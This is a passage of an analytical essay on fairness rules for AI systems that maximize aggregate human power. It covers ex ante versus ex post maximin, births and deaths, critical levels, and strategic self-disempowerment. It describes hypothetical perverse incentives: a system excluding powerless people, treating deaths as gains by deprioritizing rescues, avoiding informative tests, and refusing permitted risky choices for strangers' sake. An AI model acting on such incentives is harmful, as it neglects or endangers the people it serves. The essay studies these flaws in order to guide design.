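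Exclusion also gives an AI system a reason to classify people as beyond help. In the earlier example with eight people at 3 bits and one at 0, removing the ninth person from the list would raise P by 1 bit, while raising the power of all eight others by 1 bit each would add only 0.415 bits. The system would gain most by removing people with very little power, including some whom it could help with great difficulty. People outside the system would therefore have to control the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that deciding who counts as human could become a problem when a system affects very many people, but they do not propose a solution.

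Experts can be wrong about who is beyond help. In 2010, researchers reported that a patient who had shown no outward sign of consciousness for five years could answer questions about his life. He imagined moving for "yes" and imagined a place for "no", and a brain scanner could tell the two apart. If other people acted on his answers, a single reliable yes-or-no choice would give him 1 bit of power. Under the Heitzig–Potham objective with ξ = 1, going from 0 bits to 1 halves a person's penalty. A system would therefore have a strong reason to look for ways to communicate with such patients, but it would lose that reason if it removed them from the people it counts.

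Staying on the list does not protect someone who really is stuck at 0 bits. Nothing that happens to her can lower her score, so a rule based only on power gives the system no reason to keep her comfortable or safe. Nussbaum's list of capabilities covers more than power, including bodily integrity, relationships with others and freedom from pointless pain. Stark notes that Nussbaum bases human dignity on our animal nature as well as on reason.

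Nussbaum also wants guardians to exercise capabilities for people who cannot exercise them alone, for example by casting a vote for Sesha. The power measure would count little of this as Sesha's power, because it predicts how other people act without assuming that they know her goals. Unless she can show what she wants, the guardian's choices count as the guardian's power. A designer who wants to protect people in her position would need to give the system separate duties of care that it could not trade for gains in anyone's power.

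## Acting under uncertainty, by equal prospects or equal outcomes

An AI system rarely knows exactly how its actions will turn out, so it has to rank gambles as well as settled distributions of power. It can apply maximin to a gamble in two ways:

- Ex ante maximin works out each person's expected power and takes the lowest of those figures, min_h E[I_h].
- Ex post maximin finds the lowest power in each possible outcome and averages those figures, E[min_h I_h].

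The ex post figure is never larger than the ex ante figure. In any outcome, the lowest power is at most Ana's, so the expected lowest power is at most Ana's expected power. The same holds for everyone else, including the person with the lowest expected power. The two figures differ if chance decides who will be least powerful, and otherwise they are equal.

*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) studies the same gap for quantities that people want minimized. In its example, two people stand two units apart and a planner has to place a facility that both want nearby. If the planner puts it beside one of them, chosen at random, each has an expected distance of 1, but one of them always ends up 2 units away. Putting it halfway leaves both 1 unit away. The two plans are equally good ex ante, but the random plan is twice as bad ex post.

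The sum rule avoids the choice. As *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) notes, the expected total always equals the total of the expectations.

### Diamond's example

The best-known test case comes from Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967). In a version about power, an AI system has one indivisible aid, such as a communication device, to give to Ana or Ben. Whoever gets it will have 3 bits of power, and the other will have 1. The table also includes a third plan, which would be possible only if they could share the aid.

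| Plan | Expected powers | Ex ante maximin | Ex post maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the aid to Ana | 3, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for it | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Share it equally | 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

Diamond argued that tossing a coin is better than giving the prize to one person. Ex ante maximin also ranks the toss higher, because it gives Ben a chance. Ex post maximin ranks the two equally, because somebody ends up with 1 bit either way. But ex ante maximin ranks the toss level with equal sharing, even though sharing would leave nobody at 1 bit.

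Ex ante fairness is easiest to defend when the same kind of decision comes up repeatedly, as *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) points out. If the system tossed a coin for the aid every morning, after 100 days both people would probably have averaged within 0.2 bits of 2, so equal chances would have produced roughly equal results. This defence doesn't cover lasting losses, because repetition makes them more likely. Someone who faces a one-in-a-million risk of permanent disempowerment every day for a century has about a 3.6% chance of suffering it.

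People can also have equal prospects when the outcome is certain to be bad. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, imagines a change in climate that will benefit either the tropics or the far latitudes and harm the other. Nobody knows which will benefit, but either way the final distribution will be much worse than without the change. If each person's possible gain balances their possible loss, the change counts as harmless under an ex ante rule.

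The same thing can happen with power. Suppose two regions each have 5 bits per person, and a policy would raise one to 10.2 bits and reduce the other to 0, with each region equally likely to gain. Expected power would rise to 5.1 bits in both regions, so ex ante maximin favours the policy. But maximin applied to the outcomes ranks both possible results below the present, because one region would have 0 bits. Fleurbaey thinks no rational rule should prefer an option when the rule is certain to rank its result lower than the alternative's.

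Some economists have proposed averaging the ex ante and ex post figures. In Diamond's example, that gives 1 for the award, 1.5 for the toss and 2 for sharing, a ranking that matches many people's intuitions. Fleurbaey objects that the average combines the faults of both approaches. For instance, a gamble that leaves one region at 4.9 bits and the other at 5.4 would score 5.025, while a certain 5 bits in each region would score 5. The gamble would therefore rank higher, even though it is certain to reduce the lowest power.

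### The temptation to redraw

Suppose Ana wins the coin toss. Before the system hands over the aid, her prospects are 3 bits and Ben's are 1, so ex ante maximin gives the handover a score of 1. A second toss would restore both prospects to 2, so a system following the rule would toss again. The same reasoning applies after every toss, so neither of them ever gets the aid. Fleurbaey traces this objection to Roger Myerson, John Broome and Peter Hammond.

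He also reports a reply by Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal, who let decisions depend on the past and calculate expectations only from a relevant moment. If that moment is just before the first toss, Ben has already had his chance and the system can hand over the aid. The AI system must then remember past draws, but many planning methods consider only the present state and the future. Someone must also choose the relevant moment. If Ana lost a different draw last year, starting the calculation before that draw could give her a stronger claim today.

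Broome instead treats fairness as part of how well off a person is, so losing a fair draw is better for Ben than being passed over. If the difference were 0.1 bits, the toss would leave the loser with 1.1 bits, and ex post maximin would rank the toss above the award. There would be no reason under ex post maximin to toss again if Ben lost, because he would keep the benefit of having had a fair chance.

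This solution is attractive, but individual power, I_h, doesn't include any such benefit. Two people who can attain the same goals have the same power, however they got it. A designer would have to add a bonus for fair treatment and decide how large it should be.

### What each approach gives up

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that only a weighted sum of people's utilities meets two attractive requirements. This result is separate from his equal-chance argument for average utility. The first requirement is that a rule should rank gambles by the expected value of some overall score. The second is the Pareto principle applied to prospects, which says that if a gamble raises everyone's expected utility, the rule should favour it. The result makes it hard to combine both requirements with concern for inequality. According to *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty* (2015), economists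 have since hesitated between ex ante rules, which relax the first requirement, and ex post rules, which break the second.

Ex post maximin violates the Pareto principle when it prefers 1.9 bits each for certain to a coin toss between (3, 1) and (1, 3), because the toss gives both people higher expected power. Fleurbaey replies that both people favor the toss only because they don't know who will lose. One of them is certain to end up with 1 bit, and that person would reject the toss if they knew the result. He finds the Pareto principle much more convincing when everyone will share the same fate, since nobody can then lose while others win. Ex post maximin respects the principle in that case, because the lowest power is everyone's power.

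He also defines an ex post version of leximin. It averages the lowest power across outcomes, then the second lowest, and so on, and compares the resulting lists in the usual way. Different people may hold the same rank in different outcomes.

Ex post leximin has a serious drawback that leximin does not have when there is no risk. Suppose Ana has 4 bits of power and is considering a gamble that would leave her with either 1 or 9, with equal chances. The gamble would raise her expected power to 5 and would not affect Ben.

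- If Ben has 10 bits, the expected lowest power rises from 4 to 5, so the rule favours the gamble.
- If he has 4 bits, the expected lowest power falls from 4 to 2.5, so the rule opposes it.
- If he has 0.5 bits, the lowest power stays the same and the expected second lowest rises from 4 to 5, so the rule favours it again.

In a large population, many people will have between 1 and 4 bits. If Ana might fall below them, the gamble lowers the expected power at some low rank, and ex post leximin rules it out however good her odds. An AI system that followed this rule would refuse to help her start a risky business or try an experimental treatment, because of strangers her choice does not affect. Ex ante leximin would permit the gamble.

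Fleurbaey proves that this problem is difficult to avoid. Suppose a rule never prefers an option whose result it would rank lower than the alternative's whatever happens. It also favors any equal risk that a group takes together, provided that the risk raises each member's expected utility and everyone outside the group faces no risk and is unaffected. Such a rule must follow a weighted sum. Fleurbaey suggests that concern about people falling behind those who took no risk may be reasonable. This is fairly persuasive when a whole generation gambles with its children's prospects, but much less so when Ana gambles with her own.

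### Separate and shared risks

The choice between the two approaches matters most when a small risk applies to many people. Suppose eight billion people have 9 bits of power each, and a new AI service would raise everyone to 10 bits but give each person a one-in-a-million risk of losing all their power. The risks might be separate, as when a rare fault locks individual users out of services they depend on, or a single failure might disempower everyone at once.

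In both cases, the expected number of people who lose their power is 8,000, and each person's expected power is 9.99999 bits. The service is therefore equally acceptable in both cases under ex ante maximin.

Ex post maximin gives opposite results for separate and shared risks. If the risks are separate, the chance that nobody loses their power is about 1 in 10^3474, so the expected lowest power is practically 0 and the rule rejects the service. If the risk is shared, the lowest power is almost certain to be 10 bits, and the rule approves the service.

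When risks are separate, whether a policy is acceptable under ex post maximin depends on population size. The same service would be acceptable in a city of 100,000 people, where the expected lowest power would be 9.05 bits, but not in a city of 110,000. Worldwide, even doing nothing would leave many people exposed to accidents and faults, so the expected lowest power would be practically 0 under every policy. The rule would then have to rank policies by differences too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to represent.

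Ex post maximin is still right in one respect, because the number of victims is hardly uncertain. With eight billion independent risks, its standard deviation is about 89, so it would almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300, though no one would know in advance who the victims would be. Ex ante maximin would forbid the system to benefit everyone else by taking all power from 8,000 named people, because those people's expected power would be 0, but it allows the same sacrifice if chance picks the victims.

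A defender can reply that a random risk singles nobody out, and that people accept similar risks when they drive or take medicine. But then whether the service is permissible depends on what the system knows. If a cheap test revealed in advance who would be harmed, those people's expected power would drop to 0, and the service would become impermissible unless the system could protect them. A system that followed ex ante maximin could therefore have a reason to avoid the test. Fleurbaey notes that risk usually reflects ignorance of relevant facts, and an advanced AI system may be able to remove much of that ignorance.

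Neither version handles shared risks well. Both average bits, so they would accept any risk below 10% of disempowering everyone in exchange for raising everyone from 9 bits to 10. Fleurbaey defends following people's prospects when everyone shares a risk, but his defence assumes that expected utility correctly measures each person's interests. Expected bits probably don't, since few people would accept a 10% chance of losing all control over their lives in return for twice as many options.

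Fleurbaey rejects the view that a risk of one disaster striking everyone is worse than separate risks with the same expected number of losses. He calls this view an illusion and argues that it seems attractive mainly because a catastrophe could threaten later generations, whom the calculation should already include. When the expected number of deaths is the same, the ex post rules he favours rank a hazard that is certain to kill one unknown person as worst, independent risks as second worst, and a hazard that kills everyone or no one as least bad.

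His argument needs care when applied to losses of power. When a few thousand people lose control of their lives, others can help them regain it, but if everyone loses control, nobody may be left to help. A system that predicted this correctly would judge the shared loss to be longer and therefore worse, but one that underestimated how hard recovery would be could treat the shared risk as the safer choice.

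### The order of steps in the Heitzig–Potham objective

Heitzig and Potham combine people first, then moments in time, and average over uncertain outcomes last. Their long-term score is

L = −log2 E[(Σ_u γ_r^(u−t) 2^(−η P(s_u)))^ρ]

where t is the present, the sum runs over present and future moments u, and ρ (rho) is the parameter that sets how strongly the system avoids uncertainty. This is an ex post order, because P already combines everyone's power within each outcome.

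An appendix to their paper describes the alternative mentioned earlier, which calculates each person's long-term power before combining people:

L_h = −log2 E[(Σ_u γ_rh^(u−t) 2^(−η I_h(s_u)))^ρ]

L′ = −log2 Σ_h 2^(−ξ L_h)

Here γ_rh is the discount factor for person h's future power. This is an ex ante order, because each person's risk enters L_h before the system compares people. Heitzig and Potham prefer the main order for practical reasons unrelated to fairness under risk.

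The table applies both orders to Diamond's example, with one period and η = ρ = 1.

| ξ | Award to Ana, either order | Coin toss, main order | Coin toss, alternative order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.08 | −0.08 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 1.91 | 1.91 | 2.36 |

The main order is always indifferent, because P is the same whoever wins. Under the alternative, the toss gives each person E[2^(−I_h)] = (1/8 + 1/2)/2 = 0.3125, so L_h is 1.68 bits for both and the score is −log2(2 × 0.3125^ξ). The alternative ranks the toss higher only if ξ is above 1, because below 1 its penalty for each person's uncertainty outweighs its penalty for inequality between them.

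At ξ = 2, the alternative order also reintroduces the incentive to redraw, because it depends only on the future and a new toss always scores 2.36 against 1.91. Designers who wanted an ex ante system would also have to change how it chooses actions. Heitzig and Potham's method averages 2^(−L) over the possible next states. If designers only replaced L with L′, the system would combine people within each next state before averaging, and a toss that decided the outcome in one step would again tie with the award.

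Even the main order includes some ex ante fairness, because individual power is itself based on probabilities. Suppose the aid would let its holder attain eight goals, two of which are attainable without it. Before the toss, each person can count on two goals and has an even chance of being able to attain the other six. With ζ = 2 and no discounting, each has log2(2 + 6 × 1/4), or 1.81 bits of power. At ξ = 1, P is 0.81 before the toss and 0.68 after it. The system could therefore gain by postponing the toss, as long as the delay itself did little harm.

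The main order does not always treat separate and shared risks the way ex post maximin does. In a single period with η = ρ = 1, the score depends on the sum of people's expected penalties, so it makes no difference whether their risks are linked. If ηρ is greater than 1, the system penalises outcomes in which many people lose power together. The table uses the new AI service as its example again, and each figure is the number of bits that would be equally good if everyone had it for certain. Doing nothing is worth 9 bits.

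| Rule | Separate risks | Shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante maximin | Just under 10 | Just under 10 |
| Ex post maximin | About 0 | Just under 10 |
| Main order, ξ = 1, ηρ = 1 | Just under 10 | Just under 10 |
| Main order, ξ = 1, ηρ = 3 | Just under 10 | 6.6 |

With ηρ = 3, the system accepts the separate risks and rejects the shared one, which is the opposite of what ex post maximin would choose. This choice is probably closer to what most people want from a powerful AI system, since separate losses leave other people able to respond.

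In this example, the system rejects the separate risks once ξ exceeds about 2.2, and rejects the shared risk once the product ξηρ exceeds the same value. Designers can therefore adjust the system's attitudes to separate and shared risks independently, but ξ also has to keep large groups from outweighing individuals. At ξ = 33, roughly the value that protects one person's last bit from everyone else on Earth, the system would reject the new service if each person's separate risk of losing all power were greater than about 1 in 10^89. That limit would rule out almost any action with side effects.

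## Births, deaths and changing populations

The comparisons so far have assumed that the same people exist in every outcome, but many large decisions change who exists. *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* notes that health policies, for example, often prevent deaths and affect people's decisions about having children. An AI system that influenced medicine, housing or work would do the same, so it would have to compare lists of people's powers that differ in length.

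Heitzig and Potham's model assumes a fixed set of people, and they leave the problem of changing populations unsolved. They expect issues with population ethics to arise "in very large contexts", but these issues would also arise for a household robot as soon as the family had a baby. However, the formula for P works for any number of people, and their axiom about adding an all-powerful person already compares populations of different sizes.

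### Adding a person

The table starts with two people who have 3 bits each and adds a third.

| Rule | Score before | Newcomer has 1 bit | Newcomer has 3 bits | Newcomer has 9 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Heitzig–Potham objective, ξ = 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.42 | 1.99 |
| The same with an average penalty | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3.57 |
| Sum rule | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

Maximin counts a birth as a loss if the newcomer would be the least powerful person. Nearly every infant would be, at least if power is measured by what she can do now. A system that followed maximin would therefore have a reason to discourage people from having children, however much power those children would have as adults.

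Every birth counts as a loss under the Heitzig–Potham objective, because each person adds a penalty that only unlimited power would reduce to zero. Doubling a population while keeping everyone's power the same lowers P by 1 bit. One person with 0 bits of power therefore gives a higher score (0) than eight billion people with 32 bits each (about −0.9). A world with no people has no penalties, so its score is infinite.

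*Future Generations* (Arrhenius 2000) criticises a theory with the same structure. The philosopher Christoph Fehige held that an unsatisfied preference makes the world worse, but that creating a preference and satisfying it makes the world no better. On this view, adding people can never improve the world, and an empty world can be better than one full of very good lives. Fehige thought the only alternative was a duty to have children. Arrhenius replies that a world of satisfied people can be better than an empty one even if nobody has a duty to create it, because other values, such as parents' autonomy, also matter. An AI system that simply acts on its ranking of worlds would not distinguish between a world being better and people having a duty to create it, so its designers would have to protect parents' choices separately.

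Dividing the total penalty by the number of people removes the automatic bias against births. If two people have 3 bits each, adding a third with 3 bits leaves the score at 3, but adding a third with 1 bit lowers it to 2. Adding someone with 8 bits also lowers the score if everyone else has 9.

The sum rule has the opposite fault. Every newcomer with any power raises the total, so the rule ranks 9,001 people with 0.1 bits each above 100 people with 9 bits each. This is a version of what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

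*Population-adjusted egalitarianism* (Zuber 2018) models two generations that share a natural resource, which may regrow between them while technology improves. A planner chooses the size of the second generation. Under maximin without any adjustment for population size, the planner always chooses zero, because sharing the resource leaves less for the first generation. For example, if regrowth and technology together double what each unit of the resource can provide, and the second generation is as large as the first, everyone can consume only two-thirds of what the first generation could have had alone. Under average utilitarianism, the planner sometimes chooses zero too, but chooses to have a second generation if productivity grows fast enough.

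Parfit's mere addition paradox explains why no rule gets all these cases right. This version of it uses three populations:

- Small: 1,000 people with 9 bits each
- Extended: the same 1,000 people and a million others with 1 bit each
- Level: 1,001,000 people with 2 bits each

Many people would judge that Small is better than Level, that Extended is not worse than Small because the extra people harm nobody, and that Level is not worse than Extended because it is equal and has more total power. These three judgements are inconsistent. Maximin and the Heitzig–Potham objective reject the second, and the sum rule rejects the first. Some egalitarians also reject the second because Extended is unequal, but *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change* quotes Parfit's reply that inequality produced merely by adding people does not make an outcome worse. Arrhenius sets out conditions that are each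 plausible and proves that no theory of population satisfies them all, so a designer has to choose which to violate.

### When someone dies

If the system counts only living people, it can improve its score by letting someone die. The next table starts with people who have 1, 3 and 3 bits and shows what happens when the least powerful person dies.

| Rule | Score before | The dead drop out | The dead count at 0 bits |
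|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Heitzig–Potham objective, ξ = 1 | 0.42 | 2 | −0.32 |
| The same with an average penalty | 2 | 3 | 1.26 |
| Sum rule | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Every rule except the sum rule treats the death as an improvement if the dead are no longer counted. Under the Heitzig–Potham objective, anyone's death would be an improvement. If one of the people with 3 bits died instead, P would still rise, from 0.42 to 0.68. A system could act on this incentive without attacking anyone, by giving a rescue or a treatment low priority.

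Keeping the dead on the list at 0 bits removes the incentive, but causes other problems. After one death, maximin's minimum is 0 in every later outcome. Leximin would prioritize keeping someone alive with a thousandth of a bit over any gain for people who already had more. Under the Heitzig–Potham objective, the incentive to help everyone else would gradually weaken, as it does when living people are stuck at 0 bits. Suppose a city always has a million living people with 9 bits each, and 10,000 people die every year. After one year, giving every living person another bit would raise P by only 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit if the system ignored the dead.

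The system can again avoid this last problem by leaving out people it cannot affect, here those who died before the decision. It must still count anyone who would die under one option and live under another. Even then, the death of someone who already has 0 bits does not change the score, so that person needs the same separate protections as others who are beyond help.

If people who are never born also count as having 0 bits, every birth becomes a gain. With two people at 3 bits and one possible child at 0, P is −0.32, and it rises to 0.42 if the child is born and has 1 bit. Under leximin, it would even be better to cut both existing people from 3 bits to 0.1 so that a third person could exist with 0.1. The list of possible people also has no obvious end.

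Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, offer a principled way to treat dying early differently from never being born. They say that a person exists in an outcome if she lives at any time in it, whether past, present or future. Someone who dies early therefore exists in that outcome and can have a complaint about it. They assume that people who never live are not wronged by not coming into existence.

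### Critical levels

Another approach sets a critical level, c, at which adding a person makes an outcome neither better nor worse. *Leximin population ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1996) applies this idea to leximin. To compare populations of different sizes, the rule adds imaginary people at c to the smaller population until the sizes match, then applies ordinary leximin.

Suppose the critical level c is 2 bits, and compare two people with 9 bits each to three people with 2.1 bits each. The shorter list becomes (2, 9, 9), and leximin ranks (2.1, 2.1, 2.1) above it. Zuber considers this a serious drawback of the rule. Adding one person just above the critical level justifies reducing everyone else almost to that level, so two people could each go from 512 attainable goals to about four.

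The choice of c doesn't solve the problem. A high critical level counts many ordinary births as losses and, if the dead are left out of the comparison, many ordinary deaths as gains. If c is 0, no death counts as a gain, because power in the 2026 measure is never negative. But leximin would then accept huge losses to existing people to add one person with slightly more than 0 bits of power. Like a sufficiency threshold, the critical level also depends on how finely the system lists goals.

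A designer could add a critical level to the Heitzig–Potham objective by ranking outcomes by

Σ_h [2^(−ξc) − 2^(−ξ I_h)]

In a fixed population, this gives the same ranking as P. With ξ = 1 and c = 2, a newcomer with 3 bits adds 0.125 and a newcomer with 1 bit subtracts 0.25. Nobody can add more than 0.25, however powerful they are. Therefore, about 1,500 people with 2.1 bits each outrank 100 people with unlimited power. This is less extreme than critical-level leximin, which needs only 101 people at 2.1 bits to outrank the same 100.

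The softer rule would make the system favor creating one person with no choices over creating 42 people who could each attain almost four goals, a fault that critical-level leximin avoids. This happens because each newcomer with 1.9 bits counts as a small loss, and 42 such losses outweigh the loss from adding one person with 0 bits. Arrhenius calls a similar result for welfare the sadistic conclusion, in which adding people with bad lives is better than adding people with good ones.

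Zuber proposes a different adjustment to maximin. When the lowest level in a population is above zero, his rule multiplies it by a weight that never falls as the population grows. In one of his examples, the weights are 1 for one person, 1.5 for two, 1.75 for three, and so on, approaching 2. With these weights, no increase in population could justify cutting the lowest level by more than half. He proves that the rule always avoids the sadistic conclusion, and that it avoids the repugnant conclusion exactly when the weights have an upper limit.

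The adjustment works better when power is measured in attainable goals than in bits. Suppose one population has two people with 3 bits each and another has three people with 2.5 bits each. Their scores are 4.5 and 4.375, so the smaller population ranks higher. If a more detailed list of goals adds 3 bits to everyone, the scores become 9 and 9.625, and the ranking reverses. When power is measured in goals, the same change multiplies both scores by eight, so the ranking stays the same.

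Zuber's rule still counts a newcomer as a loss if she lowers the minimum by more than the weights allow, even if she has a good life and harms nobody. Most infants would count as losses if the weights were applied to their present power. And if the rule stops counting people when they die, the death of the least powerful person can still count as a gain.

### Counting only some people

The system could compare two outcomes by looking only at people who exist in both. A birth would then be neutral, which fits the view that parents should decide whether to have children. But the comparisons can form a cycle, as these three options show.

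| Option | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 bits | 1 bit | Never exists |
| Second | Never exists | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Third | 1 bit | Never exists | 2 bits |

Only Ben exists in both the first and second options, and he has more power in the second. Only Cara exists in both the second and third, and she has more in the third. Only Ana exists in both the third and first, and she has more in the first. So each option is worse than another, and none is best.

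Tungodden and Vallentyne avoid such circles by giving up on a single ranking. Their procedure decides which options are just within a given set:

1. Approve the most equal of the options that waste no benefits.
2. Reject any option that leaves someone who exists in it worse off than an approved option would.
3. Repeat both steps with the options that remain.

All three options in the table pass. The drawback is that an option can become unjust when another is no longer available. In one example, an option gives Ben 2 and Cara 1. It is just if another option gives Ana 3 and Ben 2, but unjust if the only alternative gives Ana 1 and Ben 3. An AI system could not capture this with one fixed score for each outcome, and it would have to know every available option before judging any of them.

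If four people could have 9 each, or those four and a fifth could have 1 each, the procedure also treats both options as just, though many people would reject the second. Vallentyne is inclined to give priority to people who will exist whatever happens, which rules out the second option. Tungodden is inclined to reject that priority, because it would also forbid reducing one person from 100 to 99 so that several others could exist with 99 each. Comparing only the people who exist in both outcomes has the same effect as the priority.

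A system that counts only people who would exist under both policies also ignores most future people. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations almost nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. The system would then give those later generations almost no weight, even if one policy left them with no power.

Fixing the list of people at the time of each decision is simpler and prevents circularity within that decision. If people stay on the list after they die, the system also has no incentive to get rid of anyone. But its aims change as new people join the list. Suppose a plan gives everyone now alive 10 bits instead of 9 but leaves everyone born later with 1 bit. The system would adopt the plan today and might try to abandon it once the first affected children were on the list, when it could be too late to help them.

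### Scoring whole lives

An infant looks powerless mainly because the system scores her power at one moment. If it scored her power over her whole life, her early years would count together with her adult years, and her birth would no longer lower the minimum just because she was young.

Individual power includes goals that a person could attain later, but their weight depends heavily on the discount rate. If an infant will be able to attain 512 goals at age 20, those goals give her 8.4 bits of power today with γ = 0.99 per year and ζ = 2, but only 2.0 bits if the same discount applies every month. The choice of discount rate could therefore determine whether maximin treats a birth as a loss.

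Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, study rules that compare lifetimes when birth dates, lengths of life and population size can all vary. One of their axioms requires that the welfare of people already dead not affect the ranking of the remaining options. This axiom leads them to rules that add up a function of each person's lifetime utility above a critical level. In their later paper, the same axiom and Hammond equity lead to critical-level leximin. Scoring lifetimes therefore deals with infants and past deaths, but it still requires choosing a critical level.

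Their 1995 framework also rules out discounting, so a life counts equally whenever it begins. The Heitzig–Potham objective does discount, so with γ_r = 0.99 per year, a penalty a century from now has 37% of the weight of the same penalty today.

Designers also have to decide how a lifetime score should treat the length of a life. If the score averages power over the years lived, someone who has 9 bits until she dies at 30 scores the same as someone who has 9 bits until she dies at 90, so the system has no reason to prevent the earlier death. A person's average could even be higher if the system ended her life before old age reduced her power. The Heitzig–Potham formula for lifetime power has a worse version of this fault if it leaves out the years after death, because every additional year of life then adds a penalty. Adding up bits over a lifetime makes a longer life count for more, but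 maximin would then give priority to whoever will die youngest, even if the system could give her only a few more minutes of life.

Lifetime scores can also hide inequality between people of different ages. Broome, in *The Wellbeing of Future Generations*, describes a society in which young people are always badly off and old people are always well off. People are unequal at every moment, but their lifetime scores are equal because everyone passes through both stages. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie objected to ignoring this kind of inequality, while Broome defends judging lives as wholes. McKerlie's objection is hard to dismiss when applied to power. An AI system could give everyone 1 bit until the age of 60 and 9 bits afterwards, and lifetime scores would be equal even though the old controlled almost everything.

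## When people lower their own power to attract help

An AI system that helps the least powerful first gives people a reason to look or become less powerful. A person could understate her power by pretending that she can't use a service. She could also neglect it by letting a skill lapse, or give it up by quitting a job. If the deception works, she loses nothing by understating her power. Neglecting her power reduces it but saves her effort. Giving it up saves her nothing, so she gains only if the help more than replaces what she loses.

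The table shows how each act turns out for Ana under leximin. In the middle column, she and Ben both start at 3 bits, and the system can divide 2 bits of help between them. In the right-hand column, Ana starts at 3 bits and Ben at 2, and the system has one indivisible piece of aid, worth 3 bits to whoever gets it.

| What Ana does | Divisible help (Ana, Ben) | Indivisible aid (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
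| Nothing | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Pretends to have 1 bit (left) or 1.9 bits (right) | 5, 3 | 6, 2 |
| Really falls to 1 bit (left) or 1.9 bits (right) | 3, 3 | 4.9, 2 |

People can gain by understating their power in both cases, and the power measure allows it. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could estimate from observation how reliably a person picks the option that serves her goal. Suppose Ana has eight options and picks the right one 95% of the time, which gives her 2.9 bits of power (with ζ = 2 and no discounting). If she fumbles on purpose until the system's estimate of her success rate drops to 51%, her measured power falls to 1.1 bits. Unlike honest measurement errors, which can go either way, this error always favours the person who causes it. She can't gain by lying about what she wants, though, because the system doesn't collect statements of people's goals.

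### Sharing the loss with everyone else

When help is divisible and giving one bit of power takes the same resources whoever receives it, a real loss of power never raises a person's final level, but she bears only part of the loss. In the example, Ana lost 2 bits but ended up only 1 bit worse off, because Ben bore the other half of the loss.

When help brings n people to the same level, each person bears only 1/n of any power she loses. Suppose 1,000 people have 3 bits each and the system has 1,000 bits of help, enough to bring everyone to 4. If one of them lets her skills lapse and falls to 1 bit, she ends up with 3.998. She therefore has almost no reason to put effort into keeping up her skills. If everyone reasons this way, they all fall to 1 bit and the help brings them only to 2.

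This applies only to people the help would reach. Someone with 9 bits of power in the same population would bear any loss in full until she fell to about 4 bits.

When help can't be divided, a person can gain by lowering their own power. In the table, Ana gives up 1.1 bits and gets 3 in return, while Ben loses the aid. Ben could then drop to 1.8 bits, and Ana could respond by dropping to 1.7. Each would rather undercut the other than go without the aid, so if they can keep responding before the system gives it out, both could end up near 0. Whoever received the aid would then have about 3 bits, as Ana did at the start, and the other would have almost none.

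### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a similar problem in *The Samaritan's Dilemma* (1975, reprinted in 2025). In what he called the active version, a benefactor would like the recipient to work but prefers to help him whether or not he does. He knows this, so he doesn't work. A system that always helps the least powerful person is in the same position, because its rule requires it to help Ana once her power has fallen. According to an article in ProMarket, Buchanan was also concerned with "strategic courage", which here means a willingness to refuse help now so that people behave differently later.

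Economists disagree about what makes this a dilemma. *Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* argues that the benefactor must not only be altruistic but also dislike helping someone who does not reciprocate. A system that ranks outcomes only by power has no such dislike, so it would help Ana, and the people who would otherwise have received that help would go without it. *Sado-Masochism in Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* claims that if the benefactor is altruistic enough, the result is Pareto-efficient and satisfies both sides, so there is no dilemma.

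That conclusion is reasonable for two people but does not hold for a large group sharing the same help. In the example with 1,000 people, everyone ends up with 2 bits when they could have had 4, so everyone would be better off if they all kept up their skills, provided each person values avoiding the effort at less than 2 bits. *The Political Economy of Buchanan's Samaritan's dilemma* explicitly connects the dilemma to free-riding, arguing that Buchanan's account of cooperation over public goods leads to situations like the Samaritan's.

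Redistribution of income has the same limit. Equalising power among 1,000 people works like a 99.9% tax on what each person gains by maintaining her own. Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities that benefit the worst-off partly for this reason, and the same reasoning can fix the example. Suppose each person can prevent a loss of 2 bits by keeping up her skills, which takes effort she considers as bad as losing 0.1 bits. She will make the effort if she would otherwise bear more than 5% of the loss. A system that replaced only 90% of such losses would therefore keep nearly everyone at 4 bits, and someone who lost 2 bits through bad luck would end up with about 3.8. Leximin ranks that outcome above one in which everyone has 2.

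The problem therefore comes from always helping whoever currently has the least power. Leximin itself would recommend a different policy if the system could predict how people would respond. Heitzig and Potham's model makes this difficult because people in it can adapt to what the system has already done, but don't choose their best response to its policy, which they can't observe. A system with such a model might not predict the neglect before it began.

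### Where leximin rewards honesty

In some settings, economists have proved that people cannot gain by lying under a leximin rule. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004), in *Random Matching Under Dichotomous Preferences*, studied matching between two groups in which each person judges each possible partner only as acceptable or unacceptable. Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2018), in *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, extended their approach to a Californian school district that had to share unused classrooms among charter schools.

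Each school states how many classrooms it needs and which sites it would accept. It gets a utility of 1 if it receives all those classrooms at one acceptable site, and 0 otherwise. The rule chooses a lottery over allocations by applying leximin to the schools' chances of success. Kurokawa and colleagues prove that even a group of schools cannot lie in a way that benefits every member.

In one of their examples, a site has four free classrooms, and two schools need three and two. A rule that fills as many classrooms as possible chooses the first school, but the second could win by claiming to need four. Under leximin, the second gains nothing by exaggerating, because each school has a 50% chance whether the second claims two or four. If the second claims to need only one, both schools get what they asked for, but one classroom is no use to a school that needs two.

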